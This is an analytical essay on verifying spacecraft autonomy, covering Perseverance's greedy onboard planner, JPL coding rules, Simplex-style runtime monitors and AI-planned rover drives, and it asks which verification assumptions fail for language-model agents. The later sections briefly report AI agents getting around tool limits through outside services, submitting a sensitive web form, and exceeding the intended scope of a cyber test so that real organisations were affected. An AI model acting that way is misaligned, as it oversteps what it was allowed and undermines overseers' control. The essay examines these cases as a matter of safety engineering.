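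The planner keeps the computer awake when the battery is nearly full, to avoid overcharging it. As a side effect, this can leave the battery with less charge than if the rover had slept and discarded the surplus energy, so the planner's designers had to work around it.

Waldram counts 159 incident reports from the mission between October 2023 and early 2025, of which 25 had some connection with the new way of planning. None forced the mission to stop using the planner. Six concerned failed activities, and Waldram attributes only one and a half of these to the planner's code, counting one as a half because it had several causes. Most of the rest came from heating data that people and scripts prepare on Earth.

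### What the clean record can justify

Reich and Chien conclude that the small number of anomalies justifies operators' trust in the planner. This is largely right for the job it now does. The planner has worked through every Martian season and the climb out of the crater, on the real rover rather than a testbed. It has also gone 656 sols without a failure that forced a return to the old system, so by the 3/*n* rule the rate of such failures is probably below about 0.46% per sol.

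That is still one failure in about 220 sols, so the record does not show that serious failures are very rare. The record is also a guide to future performance only if future sols resemble past ones. If the planner were allowed to make new kinds of decisions, much of the record would no longer apply, because it would not show how well the planner makes them. JPL seems to have recognised this, since it tested the second release separately and kept untested driving features switched off.

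The record also depended on the people on Earth as much as on the planner. Operators wrote 384 plans for 656 sols, an average of one every 1.7 sols. Between plans, the planner typically made about 28 schedules and carried out 31 activities. Each new plan let operators correct for anything that had gone wrong, and they had good information to work from. The rover sends back a summary of each schedule, and engineers can rerun the planner's code on Earth from the same starting conditions to see how it reached a decision.

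People and ground tools also stopped many mistakes before they reached Mars. Waldram reports far more incidents caught on the ground, including in simulations of the plans, than on the rover. The same planner code would have had a worse record if it had received those faulty plans unchecked.

The best test of the planner without this help would have been solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and interferes with radio signals for weeks. But the mission went back to the old fixed schedules from 8 November to 1 December 2023, just over a month after the planner took over, so those weeks provide no evidence about how the planner would perform without a new plan every few sols. The mission may have had practical reasons for switching back, since a rover does little during conjunction and has less to gain from flexible timing.

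EO-1's longer record has the same limitation. Its software ran for more than 12 years, but operators could usually reach the satellite several times a day and switch the software off.

The staff overseeing the software can also change while the software stays the same. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 engineers left the team that controls Perseverance's driving, arm and sampling. Maimone and colleagues put the loss at 53.2% of the team, and because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of those who left. The planner kept working throughout, with no return to the old system, which suggests that the arrangement can survive some loss of staff. A staff shortage is also a strong reason to give software more authority, but most of the evidence for doing so comes from a time when more people were checking its work.

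## What is given up to keep onboard software checkable?

JPL kept Perseverance's planner simple, partly because the rover's computer is slow and partly because a simple planner takes less work to verify. The planner doesn't look for the best schedule, and within a single run it never moves an activity it has already placed. Expressiveness is the range of behaviours that a program, language or planner allows. The wider that range, the harder it usually is to show that every behaviour in it is acceptable.

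### What Rice's theorem rules out

A model checker can search a finite model completely, so with enough time and memory it always reaches an answer. No automatic method can do the same for programs in general. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could build it into a second program that checks its own code. The second program would run forever if the result was "it stops" and stop if the result was "it runs forever", so either result would be wrong.

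In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do. If a checker could determine whether any given program ever outputs a plan that drains the battery, we could also use it to determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. We would discard the program's output and add a final line that outputs such a plan, so the altered program would output the plan only if the original stops. A similar argument works for any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

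Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, as they did for seL4, but the proof may be hard to find even when the program is short. For example, a few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* with *n* greater than 2, and stop at the first solution. Proving that this program never stops requires proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

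The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Perseverance's computer has 128 megabytes of working memory (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017, *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*), so it has a finite number of states. But the number of states has more than 320 million digits, so nobody could search them all.

In practice, an automatic analyser for ordinary code must sometimes miss an error, raise a false alarm or fail to give an answer. Programmers can reduce the problem by writing only code that is easy to analyse.

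### Coding rules that a tool can check

JPL introduced a new coding standard for Curiosity. Every rule had to address a type of error that had troubled earlier missions, and a tool had to be able to check it. No tool can decide for every program whether it will run forever, but a tool can easily check whether each loop has a fixed limit, because the limit is visible in the code. All of Curiosity's flight software had to follow 31 rules, including these:

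| Rule | What programmers give up | What engineers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions | Loops that run until a result is good enough | Proof that each loop ends, and a limit on its running time |
| No function calls itself, directly or through other functions | Short, natural code for branching structures | A limit on the memory that nested function calls can use |
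| No memory allocation after start-up | Memory that grows and shrinks with the job | Proof that the software can't fail because an allocation fails in flight |
| Little use of function pointers, which select a function while the program runs | Some flexible ways to reuse code | Knowledge of which function each call can reach |
| Assertions make up at least 2% of the code | Some programming effort and processor time | Statements that tools can try to prove and the rover can check in flight |

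The loop rule lets engineers calculate the longest time a piece of code can take. If one loop repeats at most 100 times and contains another that repeats at most 50 times, the inner code runs at most 5,000 times. If each run takes 2 microseconds, the total is at most 10 milliseconds.

The rule against functions calling themselves also lets a tool work out the most memory that function calls can use. Suppose a function that needs 200 bytes calls one that needs 300, which calls one that needs 500. Together they need at most 1,000 bytes. If the last function could call the first again, the total would depend on how many times it did so, and a tool might not be able to work that out.

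Assertions are useful even when no tool can prove them. Curiosity's code had about one assertion for every 44 lines (2.26%). Engineers had switched assertions off after testing on earlier missions, but they left them on for Curiosity. By default, a failed assertion put the spacecraft into a safe state so that engineers could look for the cause.

These rules also exclude programs that would have worked. For instance, a loop that follows a list to its end will stop if the list has an end, but the rule still requires a limit on its repetitions. Software that can handle 100 activities must reserve memory for 100 even on a day when it receives ten. These restrictions are a small burden for spacecraft programmers, who usually know the largest job in advance.

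A program can follow all the rules and still do the wrong thing. The touchdown code that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander could have followed every one of them.

### Plans that are lists instead of programs

The plans that operators send to a spacecraft are also written in a language, and the language's designers can restrict what a plan can express. Parjan and Gaines point out that the fixed schedules of earlier Mars rovers could not express how activities depended on each other or which could run at the same time. Operators could check such a schedule fairly easily because it described one intended course of events.

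Perseverance's plan file allows many courses of events, but it is still a list of activities and constraints, not a general program. An entry gives an activity's permitted times and conditions, its expected duration, and the rates at which it uses energy and produces data. An entry can also contain markers called resource bits, and the planner never runs two activities with the same resource bit at once. For example, operators can assign one resource bit to both driving and arm movements so that the rover never does them together.

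Because the format is limited, many checks are simple. A plan with 100 activities has 4,950 pairs, and a computer can almost instantly find every pair that shares a marker. It can also check that no activity depends on itself through a chain of others. It may be much harder to determine whether two parts of an arbitrary program could ever move the arm and the wheels at the same time.

PLEXIL, a more expressive plan language that NASA researchers developed for spacecraft and robots, lets a plan branch and repeat steps. Its designers made it deterministic, so a plan always responds the same way to the same sequence of events. Engineers can therefore reproduce a run exactly from a record of its events. But they must still check that the plan responds well to events they have not recorded, and that its loops end.

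A restricted language protects a spacecraft only if programmers stay within it. According to Ron Garret, the Remote Agent deadlocked because one programmer had gone outside the restricted language.

### A planner that never goes back

Rabideau and Benowitz write that they also "consciously kept requirements loose" for the planner so that a simple method would be enough. The planner only had to consider activities in order of priority and place each one where it broke no constraint. It didn't have to find the best schedule, fit in as many activities as possible, or even schedule every activity that operators marked as mandatory.

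In the 2017 design, the planner takes the activity with the highest priority, finds all the times it could start, and chooses the earliest. It then updates its forecasts of the battery and other resources and moves on to the next activity. If an activity has no valid start time, the planner leaves it out. This is a greedy method, meaning that it makes the best immediate choice without accounting for later activities.

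The following example has three activities that use the same camera, so they can't overlap:

| Priority | Activity | Length | Permitted start | Greedy schedule | Better schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photograph a cliff | 60 min | 12:00 to 14:00 | 12:00 | 12:30 |
| 2 | Measure dust overhead | 30 min | 12:00 only | left out | 12:00 |
| 3 | Measure dust near the horizon | 30 min | After activity 2 succeeds, until 14:30 | left out | 13:30 |

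The greedy method schedules the cliff photograph first because it has the highest priority. The camera is then busy at 12:00, so the planner must drop the first dust measurement and also the second, which depends on it. Starting the cliff photograph half an hour later would have made room for all three. The planner builds a new schedule several times a day and can then move anything that hasn't started, but by the next run it may be too late for the noon measurement.

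A planner that could backtrack would discover the problem and go back to move the photograph, but this may take many attempts. Three activities can be scheduled in six orders, and 20 in more than two quintillion. A good search would try only a small fraction of these, but it is hard to guarantee in advance how small.

The greedy method has a much lower limit. Rabideau and Benowitz put its worst case at O(*TN*³), where *N* is the number of activities and *T* is the number of forecasts the planner maintains. Doubling the number of activities multiplies the worst-case running time by about eight. They expected typical growth to be closer to *TN*², in which case doubling the activities would multiply the running time by about four. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, describes a further safeguard in which the planner considers only a limited number of activities at once and the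 others wait until there is room.

Reich and Chien give computing time as the reason for ruling out backtracking, so the greedy method was at most partly a concession to verification. But Chien also lists estimates of verification effort among the influences on the design. Limiting the running time also helps verification, because it makes it easier to prove that the planner finishes.

### Moving the difficult search to Earth

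Operators can avoid the problem in the example by giving the noon measurement the highest priority or by not allowing the cliff photograph to start before 12:30. Rabideau and Benowitz acknowledge that the greedy method moves some of the planner's work to operators on the ground. If activity B depends on activity A, for example, operators must give A the higher priority, or the planner will consider B too early and drop it. The team discussed having the rover sort activities by their dependencies, but this could have conflicted with the order operators intended.

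*Validation of Flight and Ground Autonomous Scheduling* (Chien, Agrawal and Chi, 2019) describes Copilot, a ground program that was meant to help the simple planner fit in the mandatory activities. It simulates a plan many times with different activity durations, and adjusts priorities and preferred start times until they fit. A typical laptop has several thousand times the computing power available to the planner on Mars, so an elaborate search is much more practical on Earth.

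This is a good division of work, because the planner on the rover still checks every placement against its constraints. If Copilot chooses poor priorities, the rover may lose an observation, but the planner still enforces the limit on battery charge. However, the planner can't detect some mistakes made on Earth, such as errors in the heating data it receives.

### Missing a good answer but never giving a bad one

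The planner must also decide when the rover should be awake. Staying awake uses more energy than the rover's generator supplies, so the battery recharges only during sleep. If an activity falls close to an existing waking period, the planner should extend that period, because shutting down and starting up again soon after could cause problems. The amount of energy an activity uses therefore depends on when it is scheduled.

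*Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and Agrawal, 2019) compares three ways to account for the extra time a rover may need to be awake for an activity. The first always assumes the longest extra time the activity might need. The second, Probe, calculates the exact waking time, but only for the possible start time nearest to the preferred one. The third, Linear, works out every valid start time.

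All three methods are sound, meaning they never accept a start time that breaks a constraint in the model. Only Linear is also complete, meaning it always finds a valid start time if one exists. JPL chose Probe, which can miss a valid start time. Such a miss only wastes an opportunity, whereas an unsound method could drain the battery.

How much Probe wastes depends on the rover. In tests on Perseverance's plans, Chien, Agrawal and Chi found that Probe performed almost as well as Linear. Linear was clearly better when they lengthened the wake-up time from 5 minutes to 30 and the shutdown time from 10 minutes to 60. JPL's choice of Probe might therefore have been a poor one on a spacecraft that took an hour to shut down.

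### A heating table that always gives an answer

Because heating takes longer in the cold of the morning, the planner can't start it a fixed time before the rover needs a motor. To have the motor ready at 10:05, the planner must find a starting time *s* that satisfies *s* + *d*(*s*) = 10:05, where *d*(*s*) is the number of minutes heating takes if it starts at *s*.

An early version used root-finding, which typically makes a guess, measures the error and tries a better guess. Such a method often finishes after a few attempts, but it may take many more or never settle on an answer. The planner's designers replaced it with a table that they had turned around, as in this example with invented numbers:

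| Heating starts | Heating takes | Motor is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 60 min | 10:00 |
| 9:15 | 50 min | 10:05 |
| 9:30 | 40 min | 10:10 |

The original table gives the heating time for each starting time. Read from right to left, it gives the starting time for each moment the motor must be ready. Chien reports that this lookup takes constant time and always finishes. The team then proved that the whole scheduling method terminates by showing that the input limits how much work each part does.

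The table is less precise than an exact solution because the planner treats temperatures as constant within intervals of about ten minutes. The rover can correct some of the error by measuring the actual temperature and adjusting the heating.

### Sixty seconds that JPL chose not to save

While the planner calculates a new schedule, the rover keeps following the old one for a fixed 60 seconds, called the commit window. The new schedule can start activities only after that. Calculations took six seconds on average in the planner's first year on Mars, according to Gaines, so most of the window was usually unnecessary.

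Bhaskaran, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Using a Model of Scheduler Runtime to Improve the Effectiveness of Scheduling*, estimated that 15 such windows would cover about 8% of a sol's usable time. They tried to shorten the windows by predicting how long each calculation would take, based on either features of the plan or the length of the previous calculation. This gave larger gains on plans they had built to show the benefits than on realistic plans, where the gains were modest partly because the rover already had a small program that could start an eligible activity early without waiting for a new schedule.

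Bhaskaran and colleagues adjusted their predictions so that about 5% would be too short. At 15 calculations a sol, the planner would overrun its window about three times every four sols. Their simulation treated these calculations as if they had finished on time. The real rover would have needed a safe way to handle the overruns, and engineers would have had to test it.

JPL kept the fixed window because the gain did not justify the extra code and verification. This looks like the right decision. Timing errors had already stopped the Remote Agent and repeatedly reset Pathfinder, and the adaptive window would have added a new timing problem to save at most a few minutes a day.

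### Putting a simple system around a complex one

Engineers can also leave a complex component as it is and limit the damage it can do. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor watches it and hands control to a much simpler controller before the system becomes unsafe. Engineers verify the monitor and the simple controller thoroughly but don't have to prove the complex controller correct. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance. Developers now use related monitors for language-model agents.

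The proof works by induction. Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The system starts in *R*. At each check, the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge only if nothing it could do before the next check would take the system out of *R*. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The system therefore stays safe whatever the complex controller does, as long as the model of the system and its surroundings is right.

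Suppose a complex program is driving a rover towards a cliff, and the simple controller does nothing but brake. The monitor must allow for how far the rover can travel before the next check, how far it rolls while braking, and how wrong its position may be. With invented but plausible numbers, the minimum distance from the edge is:

*vΔ* + *b* + *e* = 4 cm + 2 cm + 50 cm = 56 cm

Here *v* is the speed, *Δ* the time between checks, *b* the braking distance and *e* the largest position error. Checking twice as often would save only 2 centimetres, while halving the position error would save 25. The complex program might have been able to drive safely 30 centimetres from the edge, but the rover stays farther away so that the proof holds.

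This design needs a fallback that is safe whenever the monitor triggers it. A rover on the ground can usually stop and wait, but a lander or a helicopter in flight cannot.

The monitor must also be able to detect the boundary of the safe region. A battery sensor can show when charge is running low. But when the Schiaparelli software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong, a monitor that relied on the same estimate could easily have been wrong too.

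Finally, there must be time to switch. A battery usually drains over hours, so a slow monitor is enough. If Mars Polar Lander's engines stopped at 40 metres, it hit the ground a little over two seconds later. A monitor would have had to detect the mistake and restart the engines well before then.

Perseverance's planner is simple and surrounded by other safeguards. Gaines explains that it starts activities through the same command sequences operators use and can't change the rover's communication times. The rover's older software also checks power use, battery charge and temperatures, as it did when people made the schedules. Much of this protection already existed to guard against human mistakes.

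The software for the Gateway lunar station follows a similar approach. *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture* (Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger) describes contracts that specify what each part of the station may assume about the others and what it must guarantee in return. Engineers check these contracts against models before flight. Monitors then check for violations during the mission, because there may be long periods when no one can intervene.

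Placing such a monitor involves another compromise. Inside the main program, it can read all the data but might disturb the program it is checking. If it only reads signals on the lines that connect the station's hardware, it can run on a separate processor without interfering, but it has access to less data.

Even a perfect monitor can't make the complex program useful. If the program keeps driving towards the cliff, the monitor will keep applying the brakes, and the rover will be safe but make no progress. The monitor also won't intervene if the rover drives safely past the rock that scientists wanted to study, unless somebody has found a way to define that mistake as a boundary too.

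## How have space missions used language models so far?

In December 2025, JPL used a language model to plan two of Perseverance's drives. Engineers treated its routes as drafts and checked each one before sending it to Mars, but didn't first try to prove anything about the model itself. Other language models have run on computers aboard the International Space Station, and one of the next rovers bound for the Moon will also carry language models. The companies involved describe these models as tools for analysing data and helping astronauts, and don't mention giving them control of a spacecraft.

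### From orbital pictures to wheel tracks

Anthropic's model Claude planned the drives. Most of the details come from JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. JPL operates the rover and Anthropic sells the model, so it matters which of them reports each detail. NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* adds some information about the second drive.

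| Step | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover | Anthropic |
| Reading the terrain | Claude analysed orbital pictures and slope data to find bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples | JPL |
| Drawing the route | Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its own waypoints | Anthropic |
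| Writing commands | Claude wrote them in Rover Markup Language, which dates from the Mars Exploration Rovers | Anthropic |
| Simulation | Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables | JPL |
| Review | Engineers made minor changes to the route | Anthropic |
| Transmission | The plan travelled 362 million kilometres, which takes about 20 minutes | Anthropic |
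| Driving | The rover compared possible paths from moment to moment on its way to the waypoints | NASA |

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours.

JPL's description of the AI as creating a safe route "without the input of human route planners" is true of the draft but not quite of the plan that went to Mars. According to Anthropic, the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The rover's drivers could see the ripples more clearly in ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, and they split the route into shorter segments there.

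The two accounts also give different purposes for the simulation. JPL says it ensured the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. A command that is compatible with the software can still send the rover into sand. The simulation may well have done both checks, but it could predict only the hazards in its model of the terrain. People with better images made the only specific correction that either account describes.

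The drives show that a language model can write a usable route with some help. They give much less evidence of how often it would write a bad one, because there were only two drives, the rover could steer around obstacles that Claude had missed, and neither account compares Claude's routes with human ones for the same ground. Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time. That is plausible, since correcting a good draft is usually quicker than starting from nothing, but it is a forecast based on a demonstration.

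### Checking the plan instead of the planner

JPL checked the rover route Claude produced, so it did not have to certify Claude itself. Similarly, a proof checker verified Claude's proofs about software libraries. The checks on the route are weaker than a proof checker, because a simulation can model Mars incorrectly and a reviewer can miss a rock.

This approach can still greatly reduce the risk. If one draft route in ten were dangerous and the checks caught 99 of every 100 dangerous drafts, only about one draft in 1,000 would be both dangerous and approved. Halving either the share of drafts that are dangerous or the share of dangerous drafts that the checks miss would halve that figure. Engineers can therefore use a model whose reliability they know only roughly, provided they know the checks are good.

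Reviewers could check Claude's output well partly because it had a narrow format. A 246-metre drive has about 25 ten-metre segments, and a person can examine each one on a map. A general program with branches and loops would have been much harder to review.

*OrbitTAMP* (2026) describes a planning system with similar restrictions, designed to bring spacecraft together in orbit. A language model turns an operator's request in ordinary language into a partly completed mission configuration, and lower layers of the planner fill in the rest. This division lets the researchers test the layers separately, and they tested the part that chooses waypoints on 1,000 cases without a language model.

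JPL also had a simulator it already trusted. Anthropic notes that the rover team uses the simulation every day, so engineers have had years to learn which mistakes it catches. But those were mostly human planners' mistakes, and a language model may make different ones. Letting a model revise its route until it passes the simulation would also be risky, since the route could pass only because of an error in the simulator.

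Finally, the engineers had time to review Claude's route, because a parked rover can wait for its next plan. If they had rejected the route, they could have drawn their own and lost at most one sol.

### Why the method stops at the rover

For Perseverance's drive on 10 December, Claude chose the waypoints, and engineers could examine every one before the rover moved. AutoNav, the rover's own navigation software, chose the path between them using a height map that it built during the drive. Nobody on Earth could check those choices in time to prevent a bad turn, so JPL had to rely on its earlier tests of AutoNav. According to NASA, the rover's drivers could afterwards use a visualisation tool to see which paths AutoNav had considered and why it had preferred one of them.

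If a language model did AutoNav's job, engineers would need the same sort of evidence about the model that they have about AutoNav. They could not review its decisions beforehand, because each would depend on what the rover had just seen and where the previous decision had taken it. Checking each decision on the virtual rover during the drive would also be impractical, because the virtual rover is on Earth, 20 minutes away by radio, and Perseverance's own computer could hardly run a copy of it.

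A simpler onboard program could check the model's proposals, as in the Simplex design, and reject a path that is too steep or enters a forbidden zone. This check would be less useful if the model misjudged how soft the sand was.

People at JPL want to move such models on board. Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, imagines intelligent systems in "edge applications in our rovers, helicopters, drones". Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the Perseverance team, expects generative AI to help with drives of a kilometre or more and reduce the operators' workload. Even if the model stayed on Earth, its routes would be harder to review, because a one-kilometre route has about 100 ten-metre segments and the operators would be trying to spend less time on it.

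### Language models on the space station

The computer maker HPE has been sending ordinary commercial computers to the space station since 2017 to test them there. It says it first used a large language model on the station on 1 August 2024, and believes this was the first one in space. In April 2025, its Spaceborne Computer-2 ran Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta that can interpret pictures as well as text. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Spaceborne Computer-3 also ran Llama 3.2 in 2025.

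HPE said it intended the 2024 model to let astronauts use generative AI without an internet connection to Earth. An astronaut can check the model's answer against other sources before acting on it. A wrong answer can still cause harm if the astronaut believes it, but the model can't act on it alone.

Both computers ran for more than two years, according to *Media Monitor*. This is evidence that commercial hardware can keep working in orbit, where radiation can damage chips or corrupt their memory, but it doesn't show how often the models' answers were right.

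### A computer bound for the Moon

HPE's next space computer, Spaceborne Computer-4, will travel on FLIP, a 480-kilogram lunar rover. Astrolab (2026), the rover's maker, describes it as a platform for carrying small payloads and driving autonomously on the Moon. If the mission succeeds, the computer will be the first to run large language models on the Moon's surface.

FLIP had not launched by 16 November 2026, when Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) gave late 2026 as the target. The Griffin-1 lander that will carry it was in Pittsburgh for final assembly and still had to travel to Florida. Astrolab's website lists its first mission under 2027, so the launch may have slipped.

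The models' planned work is mostly analysis. HPE expects them to interpret pictures and support "autonomous monitoring", according to *HPE is taking AI to the moon* (2026). *Media Monitor* describes specialised models that will analyse data from the rover's cameras and its lidar, a laser scanner that maps the surroundings in three dimensions. The results should aid safe navigation and reduce how much data the rover has to send to Earth. Neither account says a language model will have authority to steer the rover. But aiding navigation could mean anything from labelling rocks in a picture to recommending a route, and the risk depends on how the driving software or the operators use the result.

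Reducing the data also carries a risk, even though it doesn't move the rover. If a model labels a picture uninteresting and the rover deletes it, nobody on Earth can find out that the picture showed a crack in a wheel. Engineers could limit this risk by having the rover keep the original data for a while and send a random sample for comparison.

The Moon is a good place to try this because a signal takes only about 1.3 seconds each way, so people can drive a lunar rover from Earth and check a model's analysis against the original pictures soon afterwards.

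At JPL, engineers shook the lander, exposed it to sound of up to 153 decibels, and cycled it between 75 °C and −100 °C for about two weeks. Such tests can show that hardware is likely to survive a launch and the conditions in space, but a computer that passes them all may still run a model that mistakes a shadow for flat ground. Roser Almenar, who studies AI and space law at the University of Valencia, told MIT Technology Review that these systems can produce misleading information and that a small error in space can have serious consequences.

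### Testing a neural network that points a satellite

Engineers have more experience with much smaller neural networks, which have already controlled satellites directly. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe how to prepare one for flight. Most of them work at The Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government on space, and one is at the Air Force Research Laboratory. They want to close a "trust gap", in which these systems don't get the flight tests that could justify trust because nobody trusts them enough to fly them.

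One example is a network that chose where a small satellite should point. It had learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation with rewards for good results. The satellite had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. These requirements could conflict as the satellite moved around its orbit.

The team tested the network in stages, adding more of the real satellite each time:

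| Stage | What was real | Tests before flight |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the network | Thousands |
| More detailed simulation | Only the network | Not given |
| Processor in the loop | The network and the satellite's type of processor | 10 |
| Hardware in the loop | Also a duplicate of the board that controls pointing | 8 |
| Flight | Everything | – |

Every stage was a closed loop, in which the network's commands changed the simulated satellite and so changed what the network observed next. Hobbs and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing with recorded data. If a network commands a bad turn during such a test, the next recorded reading doesn't reflect the turn, so the tester can't see its consequences.

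The processor tests showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and that the software had an error in how it calculated the pointing commands. In orbit, the network correctly turned the sensor away from the target when the Sun came too close. The ground simulations matched the flight well, usually to within 5 degrees, but the team ran these simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The match is therefore stronger evidence that the physical models are accurate than that the simulations can predict a flight beforehand.

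Hobbs and colleagues also propose two in-flight protections. Their watchdog monitors activity inside the network and estimates whether the network is about to perform badly. A guardrail changes or blocks unsafe commands. If the network commanded the spacecraft to point 40 degrees from the Sun, one type of guardrail would switch to a backup controller, while another would change the command to 45 degrees and let the mission continue.

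When the team applied the watchdog to the flight data, its forecast began to fall about 350 seconds before the sensor strayed too far from its target. This is encouraging, but the Sun's position is easy to calculate, so a simple geometric calculation could probably have given the same warning. A better test would be a failure that engineers could not have predicted. The paper leaves the guardrail's results for later work.

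The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes the standards used in ESA's projects, published a handbook in 2024 on qualifying machine-learning components. The handbook is advisory, unlike the organization's standards, which set requirements that a project can write into a contract.

The staged tests would suit a language model too, but they would cover far less of what it can do. Hobbs and colleagues describe typical control networks as having two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes. The largest has about 1.3 million connections between its hidden layers, while the smallest version of Llama 3.2 has roughly a billion parameters. A pointing network also receives a short, fixed list of measurements and returns a direction. Even with networks of this size, formal verification is impractical for complex spacecraft control because available methods handle only small state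 spaces and short periods.

The satellite's network also stayed the same after training, so the version in orbit was the one the team had tested. Hobbs and colleagues expect later spacecraft to receive regular updates from Earth, and perhaps eventually to keep learning in flight. Engineers could test each update before sending it, but a network that learned on board could change after its last test, so its safety would depend heavily on the watchdogs and guardrails. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how to verify such a system.

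## Which assumptions of spacecraft verification fail for language-model agents?

The methods that engineers use before a launch depend on assumptions about the software and the conditions it will meet. These assumptions were never perfectly true of spacecraft. Mars Polar Lander's software specification left out a requirement, for example, and Schiaparelli's parachute model was wrong. But they were usually close enough that engineers could find what was missing, add it and test again. For an agent with many tools and access to the internet, most of them are much further from the truth:

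| Assumption | Spacecraft | General-purpose language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification defines correct behaviour | Requirements that engineers link to tests | A request in ordinary language, plus general rules of conduct |
| The set of commands is finite | Commands that engineers can list and review | Any text the agent types into a browser or command line |
| Inputs stay within measured ranges | Sensor readings with known limits | Any text or picture |
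| Nobody is trying to cause a failure | Wind, dust and radiation | Web pages and messages written by strangers |
| Engineers can work out the behaviour from the code | Code that follows rules to make analysis easier | Billions of numbers set by training |
| Tests resemble use | Testbeds, field tests and replays of real days | Tests that the model may recognise |
| The software stays the same after testing | A version under strict control | A model that its supplier may replace |

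### Requests instead of requirements

Testers could tell whether Perseverance's planner met each of its written requirements. But a user who asks an agent to "clear the old files off the shared drive" hasn't defined "old" or said what to do with a file that a colleague still needs. The agent has to guess, and reasonable people may disagree about whether it guessed right.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, contrast agents with conventional software, which they describe as formally specified. They argue that nobody designing an agent can list all the ways it might fail. They are right about this, but the contrast is a little too strong, because most flight software has written requirements rather than a formal specification.

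Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes one group of cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. People could recognise the mistake afterwards, but a rule to prevent it would have had to define "sensitive" for every form on the web. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did very little harm.

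Having a language model write the formal rules doesn't yet solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning on one benchmark.

A language-model agent's possible commands are just as hard to list. Engineers could review the commands the Remote Agent issued in its test scenarios, but an agent with a command line can type anything, and there are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible lines of 100 characters. Most are nonsense, but some are complete programs, and by Rice's theorem no method can correctly judge what every program will do. Limiting one tool may achieve little if the agent can reach the same result another way. In some of Anthropic's cases, Claude used outside services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

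### Right once and right every time

A parachute that works at two speeds will usually work at the speeds between them, so engineers can cover a range by testing a few speeds within it. Questions in ordinary language don't lie on a scale like this, so a model may answer one question correctly and fail another that differs only in a detail.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They come in families of four with the same logic but different names, wording or layout. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on one try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it attempted each of a family's four questions four times.

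The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. The last column below shows what the 16-try result would have been if every try had failed independently:

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries at a question | All 16 tries at a family | All 16, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% | 70% |
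| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The actual results are better than those in the last column because a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again. GPT-6.2 Astra did almost no better with four tries than with one.

However, failures usually don't spread to similar questions. For each of the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues looked at the families in which the model made any error. In 61% to 85% of those families, the model made all its errors on one question and answered the other three correctly every time, so a tester who had tried only those three would have found no errors.

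Testers can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to find the question a model will get wrong either. People did best on pictures and worst on logic, language and arithmetic, while the models did best on arithmetic and worst on pictures. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. But because of this difference, a human reviewer is likely to notice mistakes that a model misses.

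These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The people who tried the original question in each family were right 90.8% of the time, lower than the best models' score on one try. The study also used single questions without tools, so it did not test agents directly.

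An agent's actions can vary between runs too. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5 with the model's usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If that was the true rate, a tester would have had a 79% chance of missing the problem in one run and a 31% chance of missing it in five. The tester would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

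### A hundred steps at 99%

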